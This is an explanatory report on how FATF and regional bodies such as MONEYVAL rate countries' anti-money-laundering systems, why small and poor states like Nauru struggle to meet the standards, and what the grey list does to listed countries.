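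MONEYVAL counts 193 technical upgrades and 9 downgrades among its members in the last round, based on FATF's consolidated list of ratings. Its 33 jurisdictions averaged nearly six upgrades each. MONEYVAL describes its level of follow-up reporting as among the highest in the Global Network.

The rules would produce more upgrades than downgrades even under a strict body, so a ratio of twenty-one to one does not necessarily indicate leniency. A country can request a new rating only for a Recommendation on which it is non-compliant or partially compliant, and it has no reason to ask unless it expects to do better. The plenary considers a decline in compliance only in exceptional cases, when a significant one comes to its attention. Otherwise, ratings mostly fall after the standard changes, as Albania's did on new technologies, the subject of most of MONEYVAL's nine downgrades.

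The number of requests a body refuses is more informative. In 2024 Bulgaria, Georgia, Gibraltar, the Holy See, Hungary, Moldova and San Marino asked MONEYVAL for 32 upgrades in total. It granted 20 and refused 12. Bulgaria obtained ten of the twelve it requested, but Georgia only two of eight and Moldova two of five. These seven are not a random sample, and Monaco, which is not among them, gained 15 upgrades in its first follow-up report. Still, MONEYVAL refused more than a third of these requests, so it does not simply approve whatever its members ask for.

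Refusals also had consequences. MONEYVAL put Georgia into the first step of its procedure for members with persistent gaps. It warned Moldova that it would automatically face the same step without enough progress by June 2025. Czechia remained in the procedure because its rules on terrorist financing sanctions were still inadequate, while Lithuania and Slovenia left it after reforms. Over the whole round, 20 of MONEYVAL's 33 jurisdictions were in enhanced follow-up, the closer form of monitoring, and seven went on the grey list.

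MONEYVAL has been less firm about deadlines. Hungary needed six follow-up reports over eight years, against a general expectation of three years. When its follow-up ended in 2024, it was still only partially compliant with the Recommendations on non-profit organisations and cash couriers. MONEYVAL's rules allowed this because Hungary had fixed most of its deficiencies and its next evaluation was approaching.

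Most of MONEYVAL's upgrades probably reflect real changes in law, but follow-up in the last round did not test whether the authorities apply those laws. Upgrades by other regional bodies may not be as reliable. MONEYVAL has administrative support from the Council of Europe and members that can lend it experienced lawyers. A body without these might find it harder to examine a new law closely or to refuse a neighbour's request for an upgrade.

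FATF's figures on Recommendation 1 don't show whether reviewers across the network as a whole are too generous to regional-body members. Follow-up raised the share of these members with a good rating by about 27 percentage points, compared with 14 for FATF members. Real reform could explain the larger gain, since the regional-body members started much lower and had more to fix, but so could generous reviewing. To separate the two explanations, FATF would need to publish the re-rating requests that each body refused, by Recommendation.

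### Progress in the new round

MONEYVAL opened the new round in November 2024 with a visit to Latvia, joined by experts from FATF countries. A joint plenary of MONEYVAL and FATF adopted the Latvia report in June 2025, four months before FATF adopted the first two reports of its own. MONEYVAL had also begun work on Serbia, Slovenia and Armenia by the end of 2024.

The other regional bodies have moved more slowly. The APG's first reports, all joint with FATF, came out only in July 2026. In January, GIABA (2026) was still revising the procedures for its evaluation round. Each regional body is due to produce a first report by early 2027.

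The early reports will be weak evidence of how the regional bodies perform on their own, because FATF was closely involved in several of them. Nine first reports would in any case be too few to show whether low ratings reflect a strict body or a weak country. Comparisons will also have to allow for rule changes, since FATF amended the Universal Procedures again after the first reports appeared.

Follow-up may become easier to compare. ESAAMLG's procedures for the new round include a scale for rating progress on each country's roadmap of actions, as well as a section on countries whose compliance has declined. If the bodies apply such scales consistently and publish the results, outsiders will be able to compare how firmly each body responds when a member passes a law but does not enforce it.

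## Why are the standards hard for small and poor states to carry out?

The FATF Recommendations are written for states with several specialised offices, each with trained staff and some independence from the others. A very small state needs nearly all of these offices but has few people to fill them. A larger poor state may have the people but lack the money to train and keep them. Both can pass the required laws much faster than they can set up the offices, so their ratings for law tend to be much higher than their ratings for results.

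Weak results can also come from a government's choices. On 1 December 2026, FATF published an evaluation that gave the United States the lowest rating for company ownership transparency, after the US government stopped requiring domestic companies to report who owns them.

### The offices a state needs

A state that applies all 40 Recommendations needs at least:

- a financial intelligence unit that sets its own priorities and passes its findings to investigators;
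- supervisors who oversee banks and money transfer firms, and others who do the same for casinos, lawyers, accountants and estate agents;
- records of who owns companies and trusts, including the beneficial owners, who are the people with ultimate ownership or control;
- police and prosecutors who can trace criminal money and persuade a court to convict the launderer and confiscate the proceeds;
- a committee that brings these agencies together and agrees a national policy.

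Customs officers must also look for large sums of cash at the border. Someone has to answer foreign requests for evidence and tell financial firms when the United Nations changes its sanctions lists.

The work of carrying out the standards does not shrink in proportion to a country's population. A country with a single money transfer firm still needs an official who can inspect it, an analyst who can read its reports and a prosecutor who could take its manager to court.

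### How Nauru fills these posts

In October 2023 five assessors visited Nauru, a Pacific island republic with about 12,500 people on 21 square kilometres. APG's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2024) presents their findings. Nauru had only six businesses to supervise: one money transfer firm, four law firms and a gaming operator. An Australian bank's agency on the island holds about 9,000 accounts, but Australia supervises it.

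| Requirement | What Nauru had | What the assessors found | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial intelligence unit | A unit inside the Department of Justice and Border Control | Police used its intelligence for other crimes but rarely for laundering | Moderate |
| Supervisors | The same unit, with three staff whose duties include supervision | No substantive inspections of the law firms or gaming operator | Low |
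| Ownership records | Registers in the same department | Strong registers, but most other agencies knew little about how criminals misuse companies | Moderate |
| Investigators and prosecutors | A police force and a Director of Public Prosecutions | No laundering charges and no confiscations | Low for both |
| Coordinating committee | A committee of officials that first met in July 2023 | No mechanism yet for coordinating work on terrorist or proliferation financing | Moderate |

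The same few people appear in several rows of the table. The head of the financial intelligence unit chairs the committee of officials. The Secretary for Justice, whose department houses the unit, is the authority for beneficial ownership and the registrar of corporations, trusts, partnerships, associations, business names and business licences. Combining posts is sensible in a country of Nauru's size, but it conflicts with the requirement that the unit be independent. The assessors could not conclude that the unit controlled its own spending, travel and recruitment. It also needed cabinet approval to sign an information-sharing agreement with a foreign counterpart.

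The assessors thought three supervisory staff were reasonable for so few businesses, but warned that such a small team limited how much supervision the unit could do and put its continuity at risk. The visiting team, including the two APG officials who supported it, was more than twice as large.

Nauru's police could investigate ordinary crime but lacked the skills and experience to trace money. The Australian Federal Police, which had two officers on the island at the time of the evaluation, carried out the main investigation in a joint cybercrime case in May 2022. Nauru fills other gaps by hiring staff from Australia, Fiji, India and New Zealand. Agency staff also did not always know their duties. Customs officials told the assessors that they were not responsible for departing passengers, although the law makes Customs responsible for undeclared cash leaving the country.

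The unit also lacked information. None of the six businesses had ever sent it a suspicious transaction report. The Australian bank reports suspicious transactions to the authorities in Australia, and from September 2017 its agency cited Australian secrecy law as a reason not to share those reports with Nauru. In 2020 the bank's supervisor sent Nauru 141 of them at once. Some were up to three years old, and more staff in Nauru would not have made the reports arrive sooner.

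Nauru shows the effects of small size better than those of poverty, because Australian payments for hosting an asylum processing centre make it a high-income country in the statistics. Most of that money, however, goes back to Australia to pay for imports and foreign workers. Papua New Guinea is much poorer and has more than ten million people. It had the offices, but they could not work together. According to RNZ's *Papua New Guinea confronts the risk of grey listing*, the country's 2024 evaluation found that agencies shared information inconsistently and often failed to act on suspicious transaction reports. Laws governing individual agencies prevented some of this sharing. FATF put the country on the grey list in February 2026.

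Poverty also makes the rules harder for banks and their customers to follow. FATF acknowledged in 2008 guidance for low-capacity countries that its standards presume a fairly formal economy. Where people trade in cash and have few documents, a bank may be unable to verify who a customer is. *The participation of low and middle-income countries*, Caitlin Maslen's 2023 literature review for the anti-corruption research centre U4, cites a United Nations report that found many African regulators were short of resources and therefore less likely to comply.

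The evaluation itself is a burden. In *It’s Time to Reform and Refocus the Financial Action Task Force*, a 2019 commentary for the London think tank RUSI, Tom Keatinge contrasts the United Kingdom, which can assign many civil servants to prepare, with governments that must take staff from other work. Many of these governments also have to translate their laws and records into English. Nauru works in English, but a handful of its officials still had to supply most of the evidence for an evaluation report of more than 200 pages.

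### Why states pass laws they barely use

Outsiders can see a country's laws much more easily than how its officials apply them. A foreign bank can look up a country's technical compliance rating, but it cannot easily find out whether the police can trace money through a shell company. A government under pressure from abroad therefore has good reason to pass laws first and work on enforcement later.

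In 2009 work that U4 cites, the political scientist Jason Sharman explained that when FATF names a country as deficient, its reputation with investors suffers, and capital flight, or the fear of it, pushes the government to comply. A new law is the quickest way to satisfy those investors. The United Nations' Office of the Special Adviser on Africa said in 2022 that some countries had responded to the threat of sanctions by rushing laws through, then failed to apply them because they lacked political will, money and technical knowledge.

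Nauru passed its main anti-money laundering act and several sets of regulations in August 2023, two months before the assessors arrived. The assessors rated it fully compliant on 14 of the 15 Recommendations about what firms must do to prevent laundering. One of these covers banks' relationships with foreign banks, although Nauru has no banks. Yet neither its law firms nor its gaming operator knew about the enhanced checks the act requires for riskier customers, and the supervisor had so far issued only warnings.

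Legal problems were again the easiest to fix afterwards. In 2024 Nauru stopped requiring cabinet approval for its financial intelligence unit's foreign agreements. FATF's *Nauru's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* (2025) shows that the country's rating on the Recommendation covering such units rose from partially compliant to compliant. Nauru then had good technical ratings on 38 of the 40 Recommendations, but its effectiveness ratings did not change.

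The two kinds of rating give a rough idea of how much law and practice differ. The table shows the share of good ratings on each scale. The averages come from FATF's 2022 study, and the United States is the only entry under the new methodology.

| | Technical compliance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members, average | 85% | 43% |
| Regional-body members, average | 73% | 14% |
| Nauru, 2024 | 93% | 0% |
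| United States, 2026 | 75% | 82% |

The scales measure different things, so a gap between them does not prove that a country's laws are only for show. Comparing the gap across groups is more useful. It averages 59 percentage points for countries that belong only to a regional body and 42 for FATF members. The difference is consistent with laws existing only on paper more often outside FATF, but late risk assessments and stricter assessors could also contribute.

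In Nauru the problem is probably smaller than the gap suggests. The assessors acknowledged that some of the laws were too new for their effects to be judged. There was also little to prosecute. Most crimes that reach Nauru's courts are assaults, and the assessors considered the lack of laundering investigations consistent with the country's size and low risk. They still rated the outcome low. A law may go unused because of neglect or because nobody has yet committed the offence, and a country with few investigators will find it hard to show which.

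Many small states have not passed the laws the standards require. Palau, another Pacific republic with a population close to Nauru's, had good ratings on only 23 Recommendations in FATF's *Palau's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* (2023). The Asian Development Bank found that most island nations in the region did not fully comply with the Recommendation on company ownership, according to PINA, a Pacific news service. Drafting a modern ownership law takes specialised lawyers, who are also scarce in small countries.

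### When a state is able but unwilling

The United States has stronger results than laws, the opposite of Nauru. FATF (2026) evaluated it jointly with the APG and CFATF after a visit in March. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), an opinion piece on a blog about offshore finance, quotes the report's main findings. The assessors rated nine of the eleven outcomes high or substantial and praised the country's financial intelligence, law enforcement and asset recovery. They gave low ratings to ownership transparency and to the supervision of businesses outside the financial sector, the latter because lawyers, accountants and estate agents have no comprehensive duties to prevent laundering.

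Ownership transparency had also received the only low rating in FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016). Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, overriding President Trump's veto. Starting in January 2024, companies had to report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury office that serves as the US financial intelligence unit. That March, FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) raised the country's rating on the ownership Recommendation from non-compliant to largely compliant.

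In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all domestic companies, along with US citizens and residents who own foreign ones, from beneficial ownership reporting. GAO, the audit office of Congress, urged the Treasury in *Corporate Transparency* (2026) to address the resulting gaps in ownership information. FinCEN instead made the exemptions permanent that August, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains. The original rule would have covered 32 million companies, while the assessors estimated that the narrower one covers 11,667 foreign companies a year. The US rating on the ownership Recommendation fell to partially compliant in the new evaluation.

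Lack of capacity cannot explain this decision, because FinCEN had already received about 15 million reports from domestic companies before the exemption. It now plans to delete the information they contain about US persons, citing privacy, information security and public trust. A government may legitimately weigh those concerns against the benefits of transparency, but the assessors objected that the United States had not shown that such a narrow rule was proportionate to its risks.

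Nauru, a country of 12,500 people, was rated moderate on ownership transparency, one step above the United States. It had kept a central ownership register, while the United States had set one up and then largely abandoned it. However, the two ratings come from different methodologies, and Nauru has far fewer companies to record. US investigators can also identify hidden owners in complex cases, although the assessors found that scattered records and slow access stopped them from doing so systematically.

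The American case is unusually clear because the government first showed that it could do the work. In a small state, inability and unwillingness can look the same, since either can leave posts empty and crimes unprosecuted. Nauru, for example, had not filled its ombudsman post, although a 2021 United Nations anti-corruption review recommended doing so as a priority. It may have had no suitable candidate, or its politicians may not have wanted an ombudsman.

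Some of Nauru's other problems look more like unwillingness than a lack of capacity. Its own 2018 risk assessment described senior officials and politicians interfering at the border, including cases in which people forcibly removed falsely declared goods from the airport before customs had cleared them. Training customs officers will not solve this problem if politicians can overrule them. The government disputed the assessors' account of corruption concerns, noting that the police had recorded no election fraud since 2016 and that only two minor corruption cases were before the courts. These figures are less reassuring because the police have limited capacity to investigate financial crime.

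### Can a low-risk state do less?

FATF tells small states that they need not do everything a financial centre does. Under Recommendation 1, each country assesses its own risks and concentrates on the worst. Where it can show that a risk is low, it may let firms make simpler checks or exempt them altogether.

Nauru should be able to make good use of this rule. The assessors called it low-risk and made some allowance for its circumstances. They were less concerned that changes to the UN sanctions lists could take more than 24 hours to reach firms, partly because Nauru had only one financial firm to notify. But simpler rules depend on a sound national risk assessment, which Nauru had struggled to produce.

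Nauru's first two risk assessments reached very different conclusions. The 2018 assessment identified cash smuggling as the main risk and attributed 87% of illicit funds to tax evasion. The 2023 assessment rated tax evasion a low to moderate risk and almost every other risk low, and it cast doubt on facts that the first had relied on. It also left out the authorities' lack of capacity, which the 2018 assessment had discussed. The government based its national strategy for 2022–25 on the 2018 assessment. The assessors found that the 2023 assessment needed major improvements and rated Nauru partially compliant with Recommendation 1.

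The data needed for a better assessment are hard to obtain. Most of Nauru's formal banking records are in Australia. With no suspicious transaction reports from local firms and no laundering cases, an analyst cannot easily tell whether crime is absent or undetected. The few officials who know the subject must also do the supervision and intelligence work that the assessment is supposed to guide. Other small states may face similar obstacles, since regional-body members as a group have scored well below FATF members on Recommendation 1.

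Without a usable assessment, a country can end up with stricter rules than it needs. Nauru has eleven non-profit organisations, and its review found none of them vulnerable to terrorist financing, but it still requires every registered non-profit to have a financial crime compliance officer. The assessors criticised this rule because it burdened legitimate charities without addressing any identifiable risk. Nauru had also not used its assessments to justify any exemptions or simplified checks elsewhere.

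A low-risk country can also create risk abroad. A private company in another country runs Nauru's shipping registry, and the assessors found no evidence that any Nauruan authority checked whether the registered ships complied with sanctions. They gave Nauru a low rating for preventing proliferation financing and told it to review the registry urgently. If a small state sells services to foreigners, such as ship registration or company formation, the size of its domestic economy is a poor guide to how much regulation it needs.

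FATF has tried to make the rules more flexible. Its 2008 guidance advised low-capacity countries to carry out the Recommendations in stages, according to local conditions. U4 notes that the guidance gave little detail on how evaluators would take a country's vulnerabilities into account. The High-Level Principles still require all ten bodies to interpret the Recommendations consistently. In 2025, FATF strengthened Recommendation 1 and updated its guidance to help more people gain access to banking. Better use of the risk-based approach is a priority of FATF's UK presidency, which began in July 2026. These changes don't supply the missing data, though clearer guidance might make governments more confident about granting an exemption.

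RUSI proposed that FATF conduct more frequent, targeted reviews of the countries most important to the financial system. Keatinge argued that minor failings in the United Kingdom matter far more than gaps in Uganda. Shorter or less frequent evaluations would free officials in small states for other work. But an evaluation may be the only close outside inspection such a country gets. Nauru's evaluation exposed a serious problem with its shipping registry that the government had not dealt with.

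### Who writes the rules?

Poorer states had little part in designing this system. Until the late 1990s, FATF made policy only for its own members, a small group of mostly rich countries. Early versions of the Recommendations drew heavily on the laws of countries such as the United States. Rich countries still make up most of the membership, and the consensus rule lets each of them block a change. Most poorer states can contribute only through a regional body.

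The legal scholar Saby Ghoshray argued in 2015 that unequal bargaining power had produced rules suited to developed countries. In a 2019 report, the African Union Commission pointed out that South Africa was FATF's only African member and that many African governments could not afford to apply the Recommendations in full. Moraes wrote in 2022 that the regional bodies put disproportionate effort into monitoring compliance rather than influencing the standard. U4, which summarises all three, warns that the literature on poorer states' views is thin. FATF meets behind closed doors, and most public complaints come from governments it has just listed.

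Regional concerns sometimes reach FATF. In 2013–14, Namibia's representative raised the issue of wildlife poaching finances at ESAAMLG, and the secretariat began a study of who was involved and how they laundered the proceeds. About five years later, under its Chinese presidency, FATF took up the same subject, which RUSI counted among the threats FATF had long ignored. ESAAMLG may have had some influence on that decision, but it could not add a new rule to the FATF standard.

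Reformers disagree about how much say countries outside FATF should have. In 2021 FACTI, a United Nations panel on financial integrity, proposed making FATF the basis of a body with universal representation, in which groups of countries would share seats. Others fear that giving every jurisdiction an equal vote would weaken the standards. Their concern is reasonable, since a government that profits from secrecy could use a veto to protect it. But the American exemptions show that a country with a full vote at FATF may also choose not to apply a rule it helped write.

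Recent reforms let more states attend FATF meetings but have not changed who makes the decisions. In October 2025, FATF welcomed Jamaica and Nigeria to its plenary and working groups as guests, alongside Kenya, under its Guest Initiative. This gives them direct experience of the negotiations, but they are only three of the 170 jurisdictions without a seat, and none is a microstate like Nauru.

In February 2026 the FATF plenary agreed on measures to give the regional bodies more voice and participation, but FATF did not publish the details with its announcement. The Global Strategy Group, which first met on 15 June, lets the regional chairs suggest partnerships and raise risks that cross regions. The group is only advisory, but a chair who reports that members in several regions cannot apply a particular rule would be harder to ignore than one country making the same complaint.

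In June, FATF also gave observer status to the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of central banks and financial regulators from 83 developing economies. The alliance could be especially useful on Recommendation 1, because its members know which checks exclude people without identity papers or regular incomes. As an observer, it can present evidence of this to FATF but cannot vote.

The smallest states would find it hard to use even a full seat at FATF. FATF holds three plenaries a year, with working groups that prepare the decisions, and an effective delegate has to read the drafts and consult colleagues beforehand. In Nauru, the financial intelligence unit would probably do this work, which would take some of the limited time it has for supervision.

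## What does the grey list do to states with little capacity?

FATF's grey list can make a poor country's ministers take financial crime seriously, but it does not provide the investigators and supervisors the country lacks. The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) spent four years on the list before leaving it in October 2026. South Sudan and Haiti, which FATF listed in June 2021, have missed all their deadlines and are still on it. Estimates of how much money a country loses by being listed vary, and studies do not show whether listing reduces money laundering. Under criteria announced in 2024, FATF expects to list fewer poor states, which will spare them some harm but also take pressure off their governments.

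### From a poor evaluation to the list

The process starts when a country's ratings, whether from FATF or a regional body, fall below the referral threshold, as Bosnia and Herzegovina's did. But poor ratings do not always lead to listing. Nauru also fell below the threshold in 2024 and is not on the list, probably because its financial sector is so small.

The country then has an observation period, usually a year, to fix its main problems before FATF decides whether to list it. The whole process takes longer. The four countries added to the list this year joined it 17 to 20 months after their evaluation reports, according to FATF's *grey list* (2026), a statement issued in June. Kuwait made significant progress on most of its assessors' recommendations in that time, but FATF still listed it.

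To join the list, a government makes what FATF calls a high-level political commitment and agrees an action plan with deadlines, which it carries out with FATF and its regional body. Kuwait and Papua New Guinea joined in February 2026, Kuwait with three items in its plan and Papua New Guinea with seven. Kuwait must give estate agents and dealers in precious metals more guidance on reporting suspicious transactions, make its ownership register accurate, and investigate more cases of cash crossing its borders. Papua New Guinea is poorer and has fewer trained people to carry out its plan. Its tasks include improving its supervision of banks, confiscating more criminal property, training officials on proliferation sanctions, and correcting several of its laws.

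FATF reviews progress at its three plenaries a year. A country with no immediate deadline may skip a report, as Kuwait and Papua New Guinea did in June. Once FATF decides that a country has substantially completed its plan, it arranges an on-site visit to check that the reforms have begun and are continuing, and that the government is still committed to them. If the visitors are satisfied, the plenary can remove the country from the list. The country then continues to work with its regional body.

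Removal from the grey list shows only that a country has carried out an agreed plan. *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, Reuters, 2026) overstates this by calling the latest decision a "clean bill of health".

A country that makes too little progress risks moving to the black list, which currently consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to require stricter checks on business with these countries and, for Iran and North Korea, to impose countermeasures such as restrictions on their banks. Myanmar moved from the grey list to the black list in October 2022.

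Vietnam's last deadline passed in May 2025, and it may now be at risk. *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial regulator, Finanssivalvonta, reports that FATF will consider "next steps" unless Vietnam makes tangible improvements by the next plenary.

### The 2024 change for the poorest states

In October 2024, FATF (2024) announced new criteria for choosing which countries to review. A country that meets the referral criteria now has priority for active review, the stage that can lead to listing, if it is at least one of the following:

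- a FATF member;
- on the World Bank's list of high-income countries, unless its financial sector has two or fewer banks;
- a country with financial sector assets above $10 billion, measured by broad money, which is roughly cash in circulation plus bank deposits.

FATF does not prioritize countries that the United Nations classifies as least developed unless it agrees that they pose a significant risk of money laundering, terrorist financing or proliferation financing. If such a country enters the process, FATF can give it a two-year observation period to work on the roadmap from its evaluation.

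The new criteria apply only to evaluations in the new round, so they did not affect any of the listings in 2026. The wait will be longest for the least developed countries. One that received its report in early 2027 and then had a two-year observation period could not be listed before 2029. FATF said the change could halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists during the round, but there are no results yet to test this forecast.

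The exception for countries with few banks suits a place like Nauru. The other criteria are less precise measures of capacity. The UN category is based on income, health, education and economic vulnerability, which do not directly show whether a state has enough prosecutors or supervisors. Papua New Guinea is not in that category, despite the weaknesses its assessors found. A populous country can have more than $10 billion in its financial sector even if its government has little money.

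Keatinge of RUSI thought the change should go further, and in the institute's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024) he called for higher standards for the financial centres that handle illicit money from around the world. The new criteria make FATF more likely to review a rich country with poor ratings, but they do not raise the standard such a country has to meet.

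### The list after October 2026

The grey list shrank from 20 jurisdictions to 18 during 2026. FATF added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea in February. In June it added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq, and removed Algeria and Namibia. On 30 October it removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the DRC and Monaco, according to a FinCEN notice to American banks summarised in Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

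The table below lists the 18 that remain. The number in brackets after each name is how many items are left in its action plan, according to FATF's June statement.

| Commitment made | Jurisdictions still on the list |
|---|---|
| February 2010 | Syria (0), Yemen (0) |
| June 2021 | Haiti (6), South Sudan (5) |
| June 2023 | Cameroon (4), Vietnam (10) |
| February 2024 | Kenya (7) |
| June 2024 | Venezuela (7) |
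| October 2024 | Angola (5), Lebanon (10) |
| February 2025 | Laos (9), Nepal (6) |
| June 2025 | Bolivia (4), British Virgin Islands (5) |
| February 2026 | Kuwait (3), Papua New Guinea (7) |
| June 2026 | Bosnia and Herzegovina (9), Iraq (9) |

None of the 18 has its own seat in FATF, so all of them reached the list through a regional body. Five belong to MENAFATF and four to the APG. The item counts are only a rough guide to the work remaining, because one item may require a short amendment to a law and another a new agency.

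Haiti, South Sudan, Cameroon and Vietnam are past all the deadlines in their action plans. FATF decided in June 2014 that Syria and Yemen had completed their plans, but security conditions have prevented the on-site visits, so both have stayed on the list for the twelve years since.

The six jurisdictions that left in 2026 had spent very different lengths of time on the list:

| Jurisdiction | Regional body | Listed | Removed | Months on the list |
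|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | MENAFATF | October 2024 | June 2026 | 20 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | GIABA | October 2024 | October 2026 | 24 |
| Namibia | ESAAMLG | February 2024 | June 2026 | 28 |
| Monaco | MONEYVAL | June 2024 | October 2026 | 28 |
| Bulgaria | MONEYVAL | October 2023 | October 2026 | 36 |
| DRC | GABAC | October 2022 | October 2026 | 48 |

Wealth does not explain the order. Côte d'Ivoire finished four months faster than Monaco, one of the richest places in the world, and a year faster than Bulgaria, an EU member. But the table includes only jurisdictions that finished. Adding Haiti and South Sudan, which have been on the list for more than five years, would make the process look much slower for weak states.

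### How the DRC got off the list

The DRC is one of the UN's least developed countries and a major producer of cobalt and copper. BusinessLIVE's *Financial crime watchdog to put DRC on its greylist* (2022) reports that the finance minister, Nicolas Kazadi, told fellow ministers in early October 2022 that the country was under enhanced surveillance and that he would follow FATF's recommendations. The communications minister publicly announced the coming listing the next day. FATF added the DRC to the grey list later that month, together with Mozambique and Tanzania.

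By June 2026, FATF had decided that the DRC had substantially completed its plan. It credited the country with five sets of reforms:

1. It finished a national assessment of its money laundering and terrorist financing risks and adopted a strategy.
2. It appointed supervisors for every type of non-financial business that the standards cover, such as lawyers and estate agents, and began to supervise them according to risk.
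3. It gave its financial intelligence unit adequate resources and improved the unit's analysis.
4. It strengthened the authorities that investigate and prosecute money laundering and terrorist financing.
5. It showed that it could apply United Nations sanctions on terrorism and weapons proliferation.

The second, third and fourth reforms dealt directly with the shortage of offices and trained people. The DRC had to appoint supervisors before it could show that they did their work well. A richer country on the list can often start with agencies that already exist. Bulgaria, for example, had to make its existing ownership register more accurate.

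A public health emergency in the DRC could have delayed the visit that is the last step before a country leaves the grey list. In June, FATF said it would watch the situation to make sure that any visit was safe. It removed the DRC from the list four months later, so the visit evidently went ahead. Yemen and Syria have not had their visits and remain on the list.

The DRC took 16 months longer than Tanzania, which left the list in June 2025, and a year longer than Mozambique, which left in October 2025. The difference may reflect a weaker starting point, a longer plan or less effort by the government. Cameroon's record suggests that poverty is not the whole explanation. Cameroon belongs to the same regional body as the DRC, is richer per person and joined the list eight months later, but it still has four items to complete and no remaining deadlines.

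FATF's statement supports the conclusion that the DRC now has offices it lacked in 2022, but it contains no figures on the country's budgets, inspections or convictions. The next full evaluation will have to assess whether these offices catch more launderers.

If the 2024 criteria had applied, FATF would have needed to agree that the DRC posed a significant risk before giving its case priority. It might well have agreed, given the armed groups in the east and the size of the mineral trade. But the government would then have been eligible for two years of observation, and might have completed some of these reforms before any listing.

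### Does listing cost a country money?

FATF asks governments to take its grey list findings into account, but it does not ask banks to apply stricter checks to the listed countries, and it warns against cutting off whole classes of customers. In the United States, FinCEN tells financial institutions to consider FATF's position when they review their policies. The European Union has its own list, which takes account of FATF's. The Brussels Times' *EU revises high-risk countries list, adding Iraq while removing Algeria* (2026) reports that banks, lawyers and accountants in the EU must make extra checks on transactions involving countries on the EU list.

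The United Kingdom has moved closer to what FATF asks. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) states that since 30 June, British firms have had to apply stricter checks because of a customer's country only if that country is on the black list. They must still apply these checks wherever they judge the risk to be high for other reasons.

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an IMF working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, gives the best-known estimate of the cost of listing. They used machine learning to select control variables and found that capital inflows fall by a large and statistically significant amount when a developing or emerging economy joins the list.

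This is good evidence that listing is associated with lost investment, but it is harder to show that listing causes the loss. FATF lists countries because they have weak institutions, which also deter investors. Statistical controls can adjust for slow growth or political instability if there are data on them, but not for an unmeasured event, such as a banking scandal that drives out investors and also draws FATF's attention. Comparing investment just before and after listing could also miss part of the loss, because a country's poor evaluation is usually public for many months before FATF lists the country, and some investors may leave in that time.

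An average across many economies is also weak evidence of the effect on the poorest. A state with almost no foreign investment cannot lose much of it, but it may depend heavily on remittances and on trade payments made through a few foreign banks.

Other researchers have found smaller effects or none. *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows* (2017), by Victoria Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro, found that FATF's blacklisting had no stigma effect, on average, on international capital flows. One possible reason is that some investors seek out places with weak rules, which would offset the departure of more cautious ones. This result does not directly contradict Kida and Paetzold's, because the two papers examine different lists and groups of countries. But it suggests that the effect of listing varies a great deal with the kind of economy a country has.

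In *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki examined records of individual payments from SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment messages. They found that listed countries received fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before. This is consistent with foreign banks becoming more cautious, but the records do not show whether the missing payments were criminal, legitimate or rerouted through another country.

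Small states often worry most about losing correspondent banks, which hold accounts for foreign banks and make payments for them. A bank that loses its last correspondent may be unable to pay for its customers' imports or receive money from relatives abroad. During the 2010s, large banks closed many such accounts in the Caribbean and the Pacific, including in countries not on the grey list. Low profits were part of the reason, since a large bank must check a foreign bank carefully even if it sends few payments. A fall in correspondent accounts after listing is therefore weak evidence on its own that the listing caused it. A stronger test would compare the country with unlisted neighbours that send similar volumes of payments.

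Since the change in British law, British firms no longer have a legal duty to make extra checks on countries on FATF's grey list, while EU firms still have a comparable duty for countries on the EU's list. If payments from Britain to these countries recover and payments from the EU do not, the legal duty probably matters more than the stigma. The comparison will be imperfect because many large banks operate in both places and may apply the stricter rule everywhere.

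### Does listing change laws?

The evidence that listing changes laws is stronger. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were more likely to criminalize terrorist financing in line with FATF's standards. Like Sharman, she argues that much of the enforcement comes from pressure by banks and investors.

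Her work explains how a body with no power to punish states can still influence them, but it measures whether states adopt laws, not whether they use them. Many FATF action plans also require legal changes, so it is hard to separate market pressure from the direct effect of the plan and its deadline. Syria and Yemen had both made terrorist financing a crime by 2014, but FATF has not been able to visit either country to check whether the authorities apply the law.

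### Should FATF list a state that lacks the means?

Supporters of the list can point to what governments do to leave it. According to FATF, Namibia gave its financial intelligence unit adequate staff and money, expanded its capacity to supervise firms, and provided resources and training for investigators and prosecutors. The head of a financial intelligence unit who has asked for more staff for years has a much better argument once the finance minister wants the country off the list. Listing also brings advice from foreign experts on where to use scarce officials first, and it can attract aid.

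These accounts come from FATF, which has an interest in showing that its process works, and they do not show what would have happened without listing. Kuwait made most of its progress during the observation period, under the threat of listing alone. That threat may bring much of the benefit of listing with less harm, at least for governments able to respond in time.

Opponents argue that the list penalises states for things they cannot change quickly. After five years on the list, South Sudan still lacks a fully working and independent financial intelligence unit. FATF describes its progress as limited and has asked for stronger political and institutional commitment, so lack of means is not the only problem. Haiti fits the opponents' argument better. FATF acknowledges Haiti's high-level commitment and difficult security situation, but the country remains on the list with six items to complete.

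An action plan can also distort the work of a small administration. Of the 16 jurisdictions with unfinished plans, 14 must increase or improve their investigations and prosecutions of money laundering. Many of the plans call for this to be in line with the country's risks, which is a useful limit. But investigators usually come from the same small group of police who handle corruption, drugs and violent crime, so moving them to laundering cases leaves fewer for those crimes. Reporting takes time too. The FATF held twelve more plenaries during the DRC's four years on the list, and each could require a progress report that only a few officials were qualified to write.

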